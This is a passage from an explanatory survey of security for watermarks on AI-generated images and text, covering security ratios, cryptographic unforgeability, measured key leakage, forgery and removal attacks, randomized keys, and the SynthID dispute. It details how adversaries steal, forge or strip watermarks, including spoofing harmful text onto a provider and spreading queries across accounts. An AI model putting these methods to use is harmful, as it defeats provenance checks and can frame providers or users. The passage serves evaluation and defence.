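Gesny and Giboulot revived this line of work for AI-generated images in 2026. Their May paper is about *seed-based* watermarks. Many image generators start from a list of random numbers, the seed, and turn it into a picture step by step. A seed-based watermark hides the message in those numbers, and the decoder runs the generator backwards to recover them approximately.

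Before embedding, an error-correcting code turns the message into a longer string of $M'$ bits called the codeword. Let $L$ be the number of values in the seed, $\mathbf c$ a codeword and $\psi(N)$ the adversary's estimate of the key $k$ from $N$ marked images. The *security ratio* $\eta$ is defined by

$$\eta L = \min\left\{N \ge 1 : \mathbb P\left[d\left(e_{\psi(N)}(\mathbf c),k\right)=\mathbf c\right] > \frac{1}{2^{M'}}\right\}$$

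Here $e_{\psi(N)}(\mathbf c)$ is a seed in which the adversary has embedded the codeword using the estimated key, and $d$ decodes that seed with the true key. The right-hand side, $1/2^{M'}$, is the probability of getting the codeword by chance. So $\eta L$ is the smallest number of images at which the estimated key does better than chance. If no number of images is enough, the ratio is infinite, and Gesny and Giboulot call the system "perfectly secure" against that estimator.

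Dividing by $L$ makes systems of different sizes comparable, but an evaluator also needs to know the number of images. The generator Sana has 8,192 seed values for a 512 by 512 picture, so a ratio of 2 would mean 16,384 images. Z-Image makes larger pictures and has 262,144 seed values, so the same ratio would mean more than half a million images.

The September paper adapts the idea to watermarks that a network adds to finished images. The adversary now has to produce a forged image, and the definition includes the network $f$ that turns an image into the list of numbers from which the decoder reads the codeword. Let $\mathbf x_{atk}$ be an unmarked image $\mathbf x$ in which the adversary has embedded $\mathbf c$ with a key estimated from $N$ marked images. The probability of success is

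$$P_{atk}(N,\mathbf x) = \mathbb P\left[d\left(f(\mathbf x_{atk}),k\right)=\mathbf c\right]$$

and the system is secure for $N = \eta L$ observations if

$$\mathbb E\left[P_{atk}(\eta L,Y)\right] \le \mathbb E\left[\mathbb P\left[d(f(Y),K)=C\right]\right]$$

The averages are over unmarked images $Y$, codewords $C$ and keys $K$. The right-hand side is the chance that an unmarked image happens to decode to the chosen codeword. So the key is secure for $N$ observations if forging with the estimated key succeeds no more often than leaving the image unchanged.

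Gesny and Giboulot describe this definition of security as a simplified mixture of equivocation and the effective key length. It is stricter than the effective key length in one respect. If a codeword has 256 bits and an estimated key succeeds with probability $2^{-100}$, the system is no longer secure under the definition, because the estimate does far better than chance. The adversary would still need about $2^{100}$ attempts. An evaluator can use a security ratio to find when observations start to help the adversary, and an effective key length to measure how much they help.

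Neither of the 2026 definitions requires the system to withstand every estimator. The May definition specifies one, while the September definition leaves the choice open and is followed by results for principal component analysis. A finite ratio is therefore an upper limit on the number of images needed, just as a measured key length is an upper limit, and an infinite ratio means only that the estimator used never works.

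The two papers also give their adversary, Eve, different collections of images. In the September paper, her images come from many independent customers, but in the May paper they all come from Camille, the customer she wants to impersonate, and carry the same hidden message. Repeated messages can make a key leak much faster, so ratios from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

### When the carrier is not secret

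The definition explains why Gesny and Giboulot write that neural watermarks without a secret key "have no security". Eve can read Camille's codeword from one image and embed it in another with the ordinary embedder. The effective key length is zero because she already has everything the legitimate user has.

They also consider a more charitable case, in which the company keeps secret the last step of the decoder, a linear formula that turns the network's $L$ outputs into the codeword. Eve can mark $L+1$ images with messages she knows and solve for the formula. For PixelSeal, with 768 outputs, she would need 769 images, a ratio of about 1. (The paper gives the ratio as $L/(L+1)$, which is inverted; its entry of 1.01 for TrustMark fits $(L+1)/L$.) Comparing this with other ratios is somewhat unfair, since Eve makes these images herself and doesn't have to wait for anyone to publish them.

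"No security" here refers only to the key. Such a watermark may still be robust, and it may be hard to attack in practice if the company keeps both networks private.

Gesny and Giboulot extend the criticism to two methods that do use secret keys. Gaussian Shading encrypts the message and uses each encrypted bit to choose whether a seed value is positive or negative. The other method uses *pseudorandom codes*, which are error-correcting codes whose codewords look like random bits to anyone without the key. Both methods protect the message but don't hide where the codeword is, so anyone who can recover the seed can read the codeword from the signs of the seed's values.

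Eve can't decrypt Camille's codeword, but she can copy it. A new seed with the same signs but different sizes carries the same codeword, so the company's decoder will attribute the resulting picture to Camille. The company's rule against using a seed twice doesn't prevent this, because the seed is new. Eve needs only one of Camille's images, so the security ratio is $1/L$, the lowest possible value. Gesny and Giboulot conclude that the carrier of the codeword has to be secret, however the message is encrypted.

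The argument is sound for this threat model. Eve can break the scheme after one observation by copying a codeword, but she learns nothing about the encryption key. Cayre and colleagues deliberately left copying attacks out of their 2005 theory.

### Security as a game

Cryptographers define these properties differently. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) describes a game between a watermarked language model and an adversary. The adversary may send the model any prompts and see its marked answers. It may also submit texts to the verifier and see whether the verifier finds a mark or, in the public version, hold the verification key. At the end, it outputs a text. The adversary can be any *efficient* algorithm, meaning its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the security parameter $\lambda$, a number that sets the size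 of the keys.

To decide who wins, the definitions need a rule $\Phi$ for when two texts are close. In the main construction, texts are close if they differ in at most a fixed share of their bits, compared block by block. The adversary breaks *robustness* by producing a text that contains a long enough near-copy of a marked answer but that the verifier rejects. They break *unforgeability* by producing a text that the verifier accepts even though no long passage in it is close to any answer they saw. For unforgeability, the requirement is

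$$\mathbb P\left[\mathrm{Ver}(\zeta)=1 \text{ and no passage } \zeta^* \text{ of } \zeta \text{ has } \Phi(\zeta^*,y)=1 \text{ for any } y \in \Pi\right] \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

where $\zeta$ is the adversary's text, $\Pi$ the set of answers they received, and $\zeta^*$ a passage of a set length. The right-hand side stands for a probability that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in $\lambda$.

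Unforgeability is stronger than *soundness*, the usual protection against false alarms. Soundness covers only texts written independently of the keys. It doesn't cover texts by an adversary who has seen marked answers or tested texts on the verifier, or by an honest person who rewrites a marked answer in their own words.

Earlier unforgeable schemes placed an ordinary digital signature of one block of text in the next block, so verification failed if even one bit of the signed block changed. Lin and colleagues replace the ordinary signature with one that remains valid for blocks close to the signed one. It relies on a hash, a short summary that shows whether two blocks are close, even if an adversary chose the blocks to defeat it. They prove that anyone who forges a text must have broken either the signature or the hash. The proof therefore covers attacks that nobody has thought of, unlike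 a measured key length or a security ratio.

The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, and it doesn't establish how many outputs it takes for a particular product to become unsafe. An equally important limit is that closeness is measured by counting changed bits, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge may not capture many ways of removing a watermark. A paraphrase can keep a text's meaning but change most of its bits, in which case the robustness guarantee doesn't cover it.

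| | Effective key length | Security ratio | Unforgeability game |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary has | A set number of marked items and a way to check candidate keys | Marked images and the full design except the key | Answers to prompts of their choice, and the verifier or its key |
| What counts as success | A candidate key that finds the mark in a set share of items | A forged codeword that decodes more often than by luck | A text that passes although it is far from every answer seen |
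| Which attacks the result covers | The estimator used in the test | The named estimator | All efficient ones, if the assumptions hold |
| Form of the result | Bits | Number of images divided by $L$ | A proof |

### Why the definitions disagree

Correct conclusions about pseudorandom codes can differ widely. Lin and colleagues observe that an *ideal* pseudorandom code, the kind with the strongest guarantees, would be both robust and unforgeable for an artificial language model that picks every bit at random. Gesny and Giboulot give watermarks built on pseudorandom codes the lowest possible security ratio.

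In the artificial model, the codeword is the whole text, so copying the codeword means copying the text, which isn't a forgery under the rules of the game. In an image generator, the codeword fixes only the signs of the seed values, not their sizes or the prompt, so the same codeword can appear in a completely different picture. That picture is a forgery if the rule for closeness compares pixels. Under a rule that compares the signs in the seed, it is a close copy, and the verifier must accept it to meet the robustness requirement.

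For ordinary language models, the two sides are closer than they seem. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that pseudorandom codes alone don't guarantee unforgeability for these models. A real model can't always output the word the codeword calls for, and the resulting errors mean that a text far from every marked answer may still be close to a codeword.

Lin and colleagues require marked text to be *undetectable*, so that no efficient observer without the keys can tell it from the model's normal output. This is the computational counterpart of stego-security, the highest of the four security classes, and pseudorandom codes are a standard way to achieve it. The same kind of watermark can rank at the top of one scale and the bottom of another, because undetectability keeps outsiders from noticing the mark but doesn't stop someone who knows the design from copying a codeword.

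The definitions also protect different people. In the game, the victim is the owner of the watermarking key. A forger might frame the owner for a harmful text that the owner's model never generated. In Gesny and Giboulot's scenario, the victim is one of the key owner's customers. The company uses its own key to watermark every customer's images, so proof that an image came from the company doesn't show whether Camille or Eve made it.

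Giving each customer a separate key would combine the two problems. Gesny and Giboulot reject this because the company can't tell whose key to use for a given image. That objection seems too strong, since the company could try every key. With a million customers, however, a false-alarm rate of one in a million per key would produce about one false match per unmarked image. Keeping the overall rate at one in a million would require a rate of about one in a trillion per key, and each check would take a million times as much computation.

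In other respects the cryptographers' adversary is stronger. Unforgeability covers attackers who can query a detector that has the real key, whereas Eve works from a collection of images and neither version of the security ratio accounts for such queries. A watermark with an infinite ratio could still fail against someone who submits thousands of altered images to the detector and observes the results.

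Nobody has yet built a practical image watermark with the cryptographers' guarantee. One proposal signs a short numerical description of the picture. A neural network computes the description so that similar pictures get similar ones. The proposal's designers found that an adversary could easily produce two pictures that look nothing alike but have nearly the same description, and the second would then pass as marked. Lin and colleagues suggest using their kind of hash instead. However, the hashes available for images compare pixel values, which poorly reflect how similar two pictures look to people, and the most suitable hashes may be too inefficient for pixels with 256 levels.

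## Measuring key leakage in watermarks for AI-generated content

Leakage formulas need a simple statistical model of the content, and generated text and images rarely fit one, so evaluators have to measure leakage by experiment for most modern watermarks. The evaluator marks a large collection of outputs with a secret key and gives $N$ of them to a test adversary, who tries to forge the mark on new content or erase it from marked content outside the collection. The evaluator then runs the detector on the results. Repeating this with larger values of $N$ and new keys gives a curve of the adversary's success against $N$.

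Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, measured such a curve for a common kind of text watermark. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, the watermark uses the key to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the model then favours green tokens. The detector counts them. If a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green and a text of $T$ tokens contains $G$ green ones, its score is

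$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

In the paper's experiments, a quarter of the vocabulary is green, so an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green tokens. For a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the detector should flag a text only if its z-score is above 2.33, which requires at least 65 green tokens.

The test adversary knew how the watermark worked but not the key, and tried to produce harmful text that the detector would attribute to the provider. With 100 watermarked texts to learn from, it succeeded in 9 percent of attempts if it had the provider's own language model and 4 percent if it had a smaller one. With 10,000 texts, the rates rose to 79 and 63 percent, so an evaluator who gave the adversary only 100 texts would have overestimated the key's security.

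An adversary who has seen no watermarked content can only submit unmarked content and hope for a false alarm, so the curve naturally starts at the false-alarm rate. The security ratio is the point where the curve first rises above chance. Like a measured key length, the curve shows only what one attack achieved, so a flat curve is weak evidence of security unless the attack is known to work on similar watermarks.

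An evaluation of key leakage needs a separate curve for watermark removal. For one of the watermarks that Aremu and colleagues tested, only 2 percent of marked texts escaped detection after an ordinary paraphrasing program reworded them. A version of the program that also uses what an attacker has learned about the watermark from other marked texts raised the figure to 90 percent. The difference suggests leakage, because rewording alone had little effect. An evaluator who reported only the 90 percent figure could not tell how much of it came from knowledge of the watermark and how much from rewording.

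### Learning text watermarks from queries

The attack behind these curves comes from *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, which Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev published in 2024. They showed that an adversary could learn which tokens a text watermark favors by sending the model about 30,000 ordinary queries. They reported that the attack cost under $50 and had an average success rate of over 80 percent for both forging and erasing the watermark.

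Forgery is now a greater threat than Dang, Lai and colleagues (2025) suggested in *SoK*, a survey of text watermarks. The survey described it as an attack that worked only on certain types of watermark and typically needed many queries. The attack in *RLSpoofer* (2026) learned from only 100 pairs of texts, each a human text and a watermarked paraphrase of it, without access to the detector or the watermark's internals. The paper reports strong forgery results across six watermarks of two types.

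Better attacks have also raised forgery success rates. In *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026), an attacker used a small language model to imitate the watermark of a larger one. Against the same watermark and detector, with the false-alarm rate set at 1 percent, forgeries on one set of prompts passed 55 percent of the time with an earlier method and 83 percent with a new one. A developer who published the 55 percent figure would have reported the earlier attack's success rate correctly but overestimated how well the key resisted forgery.

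The amount of text the adversary collects matters as much as the attack. *StealthInk* (2025) followed the 2024 setting and let its test adversary learn from 30,000 answers of up to 800 tokens each, or at most 24 million tokens. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) tested its own watermark's secrecy with 2,000 answers of 200 tokens each, or 400,000 tokens. The first collection had 15 times as many answers but up to 60 times as many tokens, so counting answers alone could understate the difference. The second paper states that its result covers only one attack and "should not be interpreted as comprehensive adaptive robustness".

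### Deciding what counts as a forgery

A stricter definition of success makes the key appear safer. When Aremu and colleagues dropped the requirement that a forged text be harmful, the success rate with 10,000 texts rose to as much as 100 percent. Some of the attempts that had counted as failures were not evidence that the watermark was secure. In one, the forged text scored 7.97, far above the threshold, but the attacker's own language model had refused to write anything harmful. With a model that complied, the same knowledge of the key would have produced a successful forgery.

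A quality requirement has a similar effect. *MarkSec* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on text watermarks, includes a forgery attack whose outputs the detector accepted 98 to 100 percent of the time. Only 47 to 64 percent were both accepted and rated good enough by a language model. The acceptance rate is the better measure of leakage because it shows that the attacker had learned nearly everything needed to satisfy the detector, while the combined rate is a better guide to the harm this attacker could do. A report should give both, along with the acceptance rate for ordinary text from the same model, which was zero in these tests.

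Papers also differ in how they count poor forgeries. Aremu and colleagues divide the successes by all attempts, while *StealthInk* leaves out texts that GPT-4 scored below 6.5. If an attacker writes 100 texts, of which 60 are good enough, and the detector accepts 45 of those 60, the success rate is 45 percent by the first method and 75 percent by the second.

A strict false-alarm rate makes forging harder, but it also makes the detector miss more genuine marks. *CSGuard* (2026) reports both effects for an image watermark. At a false-alarm rate of one in ten billion, less than 30 percent of forgeries succeeded, while the detector still found the mark in about 80 percent of images with ordinary damage. Loosening the threshold raised the forgery rate. Both figures need to be measured at the same threshold, because a developer could make almost any watermark look good by reporting forgery at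 a strict threshold and robustness at a loose one.

The result can also depend on which image generator the attacker uses in the test. In *CSGuard*, only 6.25 percent of forgeries succeeded when the attacker's generator had a different architecture from the target's. *Reject and Report* (2026) tested several defences for a watermark based on pseudorandom codes. With one of them, the detector accepted 73 percent of the forgeries made with Stable Diffusion 2.1, but only 13 percent of those made by the same method with version 1.5. Real attackers can try several generators and keep whichever works best, so the evaluator should report the highest rate rather than the average.

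### One key or several

Most of these tests use a single key for every output. Aremu and colleagues propose a simple alternative, randomized key selection. The provider keeps $r$ keys and picks one at random for each answer. The detector tries all of them and accepts the text only if it finds a mark with exactly one key. An adversary who can't tell which key marked which answer learns a mixture of several watermarks, and forgeries based on the mixture tend to match more than one key.

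The test covered four versions of the green-list watermark, with an attacker who learned from 10,000 texts. The table gives the share of attempts that produced harmful text the detector accepted, for two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and RealHarmfulQ.

| Watermark | AdvBench, one key | AdvBench, four keys | RealHarmfulQ, one key | RealHarmfulQ, four keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfHash | 75% | 26% | 67% | 23% |
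| Soft | 80% | 23% | 75% | 20% |
| Hard | 87% | 15% | 85% | 18% |
| Unigram | 77% | 16% | 64% | 16% |

Some of the improvement comes from spreading the answers over four keys, and some from rejecting texts in which several keys find a mark. To separate the two effects, the researchers also tested a detector that accepted a text if *any* key found a mark. With this detector, forgery for SelfHash on AdvBench fell from 75 to 50 percent, and the exactly-one rule lowered it further to 26 percent. For Unigram, spreading the answers lowered forgery only from 77 to 68 percent, and most of the improvement came from the exactly-one rule.

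Against another attack, which trains a language model to imitate the marked answers, using four keys reduced the forgery success rate from 82 to 6 percent on AdvBench and from 74 to 1 percent on RealHarmfulQ. The paper's abstract reports that success drops "from as high as 87%" to "as low as 1%", but those figures come from different attacks, and the 87 percent rate fell to 15 percent.

### A limit that doesn't depend on the number of samples

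Aremu and colleagues also derive an upper limit on forgery that holds however many texts the adversary collects. Suppose that a forged text sets off each of the $r$ detectors with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that exactly one responds is

$$P_1 = r\,p\,(1-p)^{r-1}$$

The adversary does best when $p = 1/r$, which gives a limit of $\left(\frac{r-1}{r}\right)^{r-1}$. The limit is 50 percent with two keys and 42 percent with four, and it stays above about 37 percent however many keys the provider uses. In practice, extra keys helped more than the limit suggests. With eight keys and a larger provider model, the measured rates were 12 percent on AdvBench and 6 percent on RealHarmfulQ.

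The researchers acknowledge that a limit of 42 percent per attempt is far from what cryptographers mean by unforgeable. The limit also depends heavily on the detectors responding independently. An adversary who has managed to separate the answers by key could pick one of the four keys at random for each attempt and imitate only that one. Each detector would still respond a quarter of the time, but exactly one would respond to each attempt, so every forgery would succeed.

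Aremu and colleagues tested how close an adversary could come to this. One attacker learned to sort answers by key from a set of labelled examples. With 5,000 labelled answers per key, it sorted 92 percent correctly and forged successfully 65 percent of the time. An attacker would normally need a leak from the provider to get such labels, but a second attacker used none and grouped the answers by their word statistics. The next table shows the second attacker's success when it knew the type of watermark and the number of keys.

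| Answers collected per key | SelfHash | Unigram |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 18% |
| 200 | 3% | 33% |
| 500 | 5% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 57% |
| 5,000 | 38% | 62% |

Unigram uses the same green list throughout a text, so each key produces its own pattern of frequent words, which makes the answers easier to sort by key. Unigram exceeded the 42 percent limit with only 500 answers per key, because the limit no longer applies once an attacker can separate the keys. SelfHash changes the list with the preceding tokens. Its curve stays nearly flat up to 500 answers per key and then jumps to 35 percent, so a test that stopped at 500 would have missed the problem.

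Some attacks unexpectedly did better with less information. The success rate against SelfHash was slightly higher, at 45 percent, when the attacker did *not* know how many keys there were. When the attacker knew neither the number of keys nor the type of watermark, the success rate fell from 35 percent with 1,000 answers per key to zero with 5,000. A sensible adversary could discard the extra answers, so the drop is a weakness of this attack. An evaluator should therefore use the best result at any size up to $N$ answers per key as the success rate for $N$.

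### What extra keys cost

Checking four keys takes about four times as much computation as checking one. For text this hardly matters, because each check takes microseconds. Tree-Ring, a seed-based image watermark, is much slower to check because the detector has to run the generator backwards. (That step doesn't depend on the key, so in principle a provider could do it once and compare the result with every key.)

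More keys also mean more chances of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, keeping the overall rate at $\alpha_{\text{all}}$ requires a rate for each key of

$$\alpha = 1-(1-\alpha_{\text{all}})^{1/r}$$

With four keys and an overall rate of 1 percent, each key gets about 0.25 percent. This raises the threshold from 2.33 to about 2.81, or from 65 green tokens to 68 in a text of 200, so the detector misses a few more genuine texts. In the experiments, the share it failed to accept rose from zero with one key to 3 percent with four.

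Using several keys lets the provider detect some failed forgeries, because a text that sets off two keys is suspicious. With only one key, a failed forgery looks like any other unmarked text. If each forgery has a 30 percent chance of setting off two keys, an adversary who releases ten independent forgeries has a 97 percent chance of having at least one detected this way. An honest user who combines parts of two answers can also set off two keys, so Aremu and colleagues recommend sending such texts for review rather than accusing anyone of forgery. *Reject and Report* counts acceptances and alerts separately. Evaluators should do the same, because a forgery that raises an alert is much less useful to the adversary than one the detector ignores.

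### The preliminary image experiment

Aremu and colleagues tried the same defence on Tree-Ring, using an attack that averages watermarked images to bring out the pattern they share. Forgery succeeded every time against a single key, whether the attacker had 5 images or 5,000. With four keys, it succeeded about 2 percent of the time.

The 2 percent figure applies only to collections of 200 images or more. With five images, the forgery rate against four keys was 45 percent, probably because small collections are often unbalanced. If each of five images is equally likely to carry any of four keys, at least three will share a key about 41 percent of the time, and that key's pattern may then dominate the average. In a collection of 200, the keys are nearly balanced, and the forgery usually sets off several detectors.

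An adversary with 5,000 images can still choose to average only five, so 2 percent isn't a safe estimate for large collections either. The researchers answer that forgeries from so few images look bad. They measured image quality at 17.4 decibels for five images, a typical error of about 34 grey levels out of 255. They regard forgeries from 50 images or more as usable, but even with 5,000 images the quality was only 22.5 decibels, a typical error of about 19 grey levels, which is still visible. Whether the defence allows 2 percent of forgeries or 45 percent depends largely on how much visible damage the evaluator thinks a forger would accept, so the evaluator needs to set that limit before the test.

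The experiment also used only one kind of attack. Other researchers have forged Tree-Ring marks from a single marked image by making a new picture resemble it in the generator's internal representation. Since one image carries only one key, choosing keys at random offers no protection against this attack. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge this and show a successful example. Their image result is good evidence that using several keys can disrupt an averaging attack, but not that it makes Tree-Ring hard to forge.

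### The SynthID dispute

In April 2026 a software developer claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, using about 200 images from Gemini and no inside access. The developer published code and a written account, and said the work could be used to strip the watermark from images or insert it into others. Weatherbed reported the claim for The Verge in *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, along with Google's reply: "It is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks."

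The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggested. The developer admitted being unable to delete the mark and said the best result was to confuse the detector until "it gives up". Google's word "systematically" does not rule out a tool that sometimes works. The quoted sentence also addresses only removal, although the article says that Google rejects the claim more generally. Weatherbed, who had not tried the tool, concluded that SynthID did not seem to be broken badly enough for an unskilled person to download and use a tool against it. A month later, *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia* in Ars Technica reported Google's statement that none of the claimed bypasses worked.

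Neither side's evidence settles how much the 200 images leaked, because the developer chose the examples and Google gave no test results. Google DeepMind's paper, *SynthID-Image*, lists the extraction of secrets among the threats to a watermark, but its published results cover only image quality and robustness. It also describes a defence in which Google trains the embedder to make each mark depend on the image that carries it, so that a mark taken from one image should not work on another. If this succeeds, a pattern estimated from 200 images would be of little use on new ones.

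An independent test could show whether the tool's success depends on knowledge of the key. The tester would need several hundred new, varied Gemini images that were not used to develop the tool, and would fix the detector version, the threshold and the limit on visible damage in advance. The tester should also leave some marked images unaltered and apply ordinary damage to others, matching the size of the tool's changes. If ordinary damage hides the mark as often as the tool does, the tool's success does not depend on knowledge of the key. If the tool never succeeded on 500 images, its success rate on similar images would be below about 0.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

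The claim that the tool can insert marks needs a separate test on unmarked photographs, which would take fewer images to give a convincing result. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the detector should flag about one unmarked photograph in a thousand, so if it flagged even ten in a hundred after the tool had altered them, that would be strong evidence that the tool can forge the mark. To measure leakage, the tester would repeat the test with patterns estimated from 20, 50, 100 and 200 images. If the success rate rose with the number of images, that would show that the images leak information about the key.

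Success on a few images would still not amount to recovering the key. In the attack that Gesny and Giboulot study, a good estimate of the key lets the adversary put any message into any image, and nothing published in April showed that kind of control. But if the claim turned out to be right, Google would have difficulty fixing the problem, since an embedder is much harder to update than a detector.

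### How a public detector changes what the adversary sees

When Google DeepMind described SynthID in October 2025, only trusted testers could use its verification service. *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) announced on 20 November that anyone could upload an image to Gemini and ask whether Google's AI had made it. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported that Google later launched a detection service for software developers and added the checks to its Chrome browser. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that the SynthID detector had its full release on 7 October 2026 and would cover content beyond that of Google and its initial partners. An evaluation of SynthID can therefore no longer assume that an adversary only collects images, since the adversary can also query a detector.

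The Gemini app limits how fast such an adversary can learn. *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, published by Google, says a user gets about ten image checks in any 24 hours, and the answer can be yes, no or unclear. An attack on a basic spread-spectrum watermark might need 10,000 queries, which would take one account almost three years but a hundred accounts only ten days. SynthID is not a basic spread-spectrum watermark, so the real number could be much higher or lower, but a per-account limit slows an adversary less if the provider can't stop them from using many accounts. The developers' service needs its own assessment because the app's limit may not apply to it.

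The app is also an unreliable way to test claims that a watermark has been removed. The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini three times about the same picture of a woman's arrest. The first answer was that SynthID had detected AI editing, the second that the picture was an authentic photograph, and the third that SynthID showed it was not made with Google AI. Gemini had not run the SynthID check for the second answer. In *Warning*, a report for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Schenk (2026) found that Gemini seemed to mix up results within a conversation and gave both false positives and false negatives. If Gemini reports no watermark in an edited image, the fault may therefore lie in the chatbot rather than the watermark. According to Google's help page, very simple or abstract content may also lack the detail to carry a mark, so a negative answer is even weaker evidence for such images.

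A false alarm can be mistaken for a forged mark, because the two look the same from the outside. In October 2026 Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Nothing suggests that anyone had forged a mark in those images. Google then updated the detector. A forgery test on the public service needs unmarked controls run on the same day, because an update can change the false-alarm rate without notice.

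Wider adoption may give some people more information than a detector's yes-or-no answers. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners. If a partner marks its own images after generating them, its staff have pairs of original and marked images, which make attacks easier. A leakage curve for marked images alone would then describe what the public can learn, and the evaluator would need a second curve for a partner's employees.

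## Testing the same watermark at several levels of adversary knowledge

An outsider with one marked picture and an employee with the detector's code may have very different chances of successfully attacking the same watermark. An evaluator can measure the difference by keeping the watermark, its visibility and its false-alarm rate fixed, and changing only what the adversary knows and can observe. Gesny and Giboulot did this for the 2008 watermark Broken Arrows and for two watermarks that rely on neural networks, VideoSeal and TrustMark. Public contests have made similar but less controlled comparisons by giving contestants more information or access in stages.

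### Making three watermarks comparable

Broken Arrows carries no message, whereas VideoSeal carries 256 bits and TrustMark 100. To compare them, Gesny and Giboulot turned the neural watermarks into yes-or-no detectors. A neural decoder normally computes one number for each bit and then rounds it to 0 or 1. They skipped the rounding, treated the list of numbers as a direction, and measured how close it was to the direction for the expected message. Broken Arrows already works this way, using cones around secret directions. Gesny and Giboulot also corrected the networks' outputs so that those for unmarked images would point in all directions equally often, because the formula for the false-alarm rate assumes this.

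All three detectors could then run at the BOWS-2 false-alarm rate of one in a million, although the design paper, *Broken Arrows*, gives the rate as below three in a million.

The watermarks also had to be equally faint, or a designer could win simply by embedding a stronger mark. Gesny and Giboulot measured faintness by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. Take two images whose pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let $E$ be the average squared difference between matching values. Then

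$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{E}$$

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a smaller difference. On the usual scale of 255 grey levels, the typical error per value is $255 \times 10^{-\mathrm{PSNR}/20}$, which is about a quarter of a grey level at 60 dB, 2.6 levels at 40 dB and 8 levels at 30 dB. Each 20 dB increase cuts the error by a factor of ten. They scaled each watermark to 42 dB, a typical change of two grey levels, and put it into 200 photographs of 1024 by 1024 pixels.

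Two slips in the paper could mislead anyone who repeats the test. The formula for scaling the watermark lacks a minus sign in its exponent, and as printed it would make the watermark's strength more than a hundred times the full range from black to white. The text also describes an attack as successful when the detector's p-value falls below the threshold, but a p-value below the threshold means the detector still detects the watermark. The formula for the attack success rate is correct on this point.

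### Four adversaries

| Scenario | What the adversary has | Feedback and effort |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The whole detector, including the key | Exact calculation for Broken Arrows, a search of up to 250 queries for the neural watermarks |
| Black-box | A detector that answers yes or no | 2,000 queries per image |
| Oracle | No detector, but a substitute that scores the image | The substitute's score guides the attack or tells it when to stop |
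| Blind | Nothing but the marked image | None, so the adversary sets the strength of the change in advance |

In most watermarking research, an "oracle" is the real detector, which the adversary can query. Gesny and Giboulot use the word for a program that has no information about the watermark. One of their oracles is a network that rates how an image looks, and the other is the PSNR, which the adversary uses to check whether the damage has reached a limit.

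Gesny and Giboulot give the white-box adversary even the key of Broken Arrows, which is more than Kerckhoffs's principle allows. They call this unfair to Broken Arrows, but it let them calculate the best attack with a formula. For the neural watermarks they had to search for an attack, and the search may miss the smallest change that works. A better search could only make those watermarks look less secure.

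For each scenario, they plotted the share of images that had lost their watermark against the damage to the image, counting only the most effective attack at each level of damage. This is useful because a success rate means little without the damage that the adversary was willing to accept. Comparing watermarks within a scenario is safer than comparing scenarios, because the adversaries differed in their attack programs and number of attempts as well as in their knowledge. Some of the gap between white-box and black-box results, for example, may come from the programs.

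### How the ranking changed

In the blind scenario, the three watermarks performed nearly equally well. JPEG compression at quality 5 was the only ordinary edit that had any effect, and only TrustMark was not robust to it. Redrawing the image with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind most image generators, worked equally well against all three. Every attack that erased a mark reduced the image quality to 30 dB or worse. VideoSeal performed slightly better than the others, and an evaluator who ran only this test would probably have recommended it.

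The white-box results were completely different. Changes near 60 dB were enough to erase the neural watermarks, while Broken Arrows held out in some images until the damage reached about 40 dB. A PSNR of 60 dB is equivalent to altering one colour value in 15 by a single grey level, which nobody would see. Such small changes can work because the adversary moves the image straight towards the detector's border, whereas noise mostly moves it sideways. Gesny and Giboulot add that a network learns from a finite set of images, so the region it recognises as marked is full of blind spots, and full access to the network makes them easy to find. (An evaluator should save the altered image as an ordinary file before running the detector, since rounding to whole grey levels could undo part of a change this small.)

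The hardest images marked with Broken Arrows were about as hard to attack as a watermark of this strength can make them. Restoring the original photograph removes any watermark, and at 42 dB the original is only two grey levels away. The smallest successful change can therefore never be worse than 42 dB, unless the detector falsely finds a watermark in the original. The figure of about 40 dB is slightly worse than this limit, so either it is approximate or the formula is not quite optimal for damage measured in pixels.

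In the black-box scenario, removing the mark from every image took changes more than five times as large for Broken Arrows as for the neural watermarks, a difference of nearly 15 dB. This surprised Gesny and Giboulot, because the attack works best on detectors with flat borders, which Broken Arrows has. They attribute the result to the attack's starting point. The adversary starts from a badly damaged image that the detector rejects and then improves it, and progress was slow against Broken Arrows because the starting image was worse.

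If that is right, some of the 15 dB reflects the limit of 2,000 queries. The white-box result proves that much smaller successful changes to Broken Arrows exist, and an adversary with more queries might get closer to them. Attacks on basic spread-spectrum watermarks need about one query per marked value. That rule may not hold for Broken Arrows, but the mark in this test was spread over 60,492 values, so by that rule 2,000 queries is a small number.

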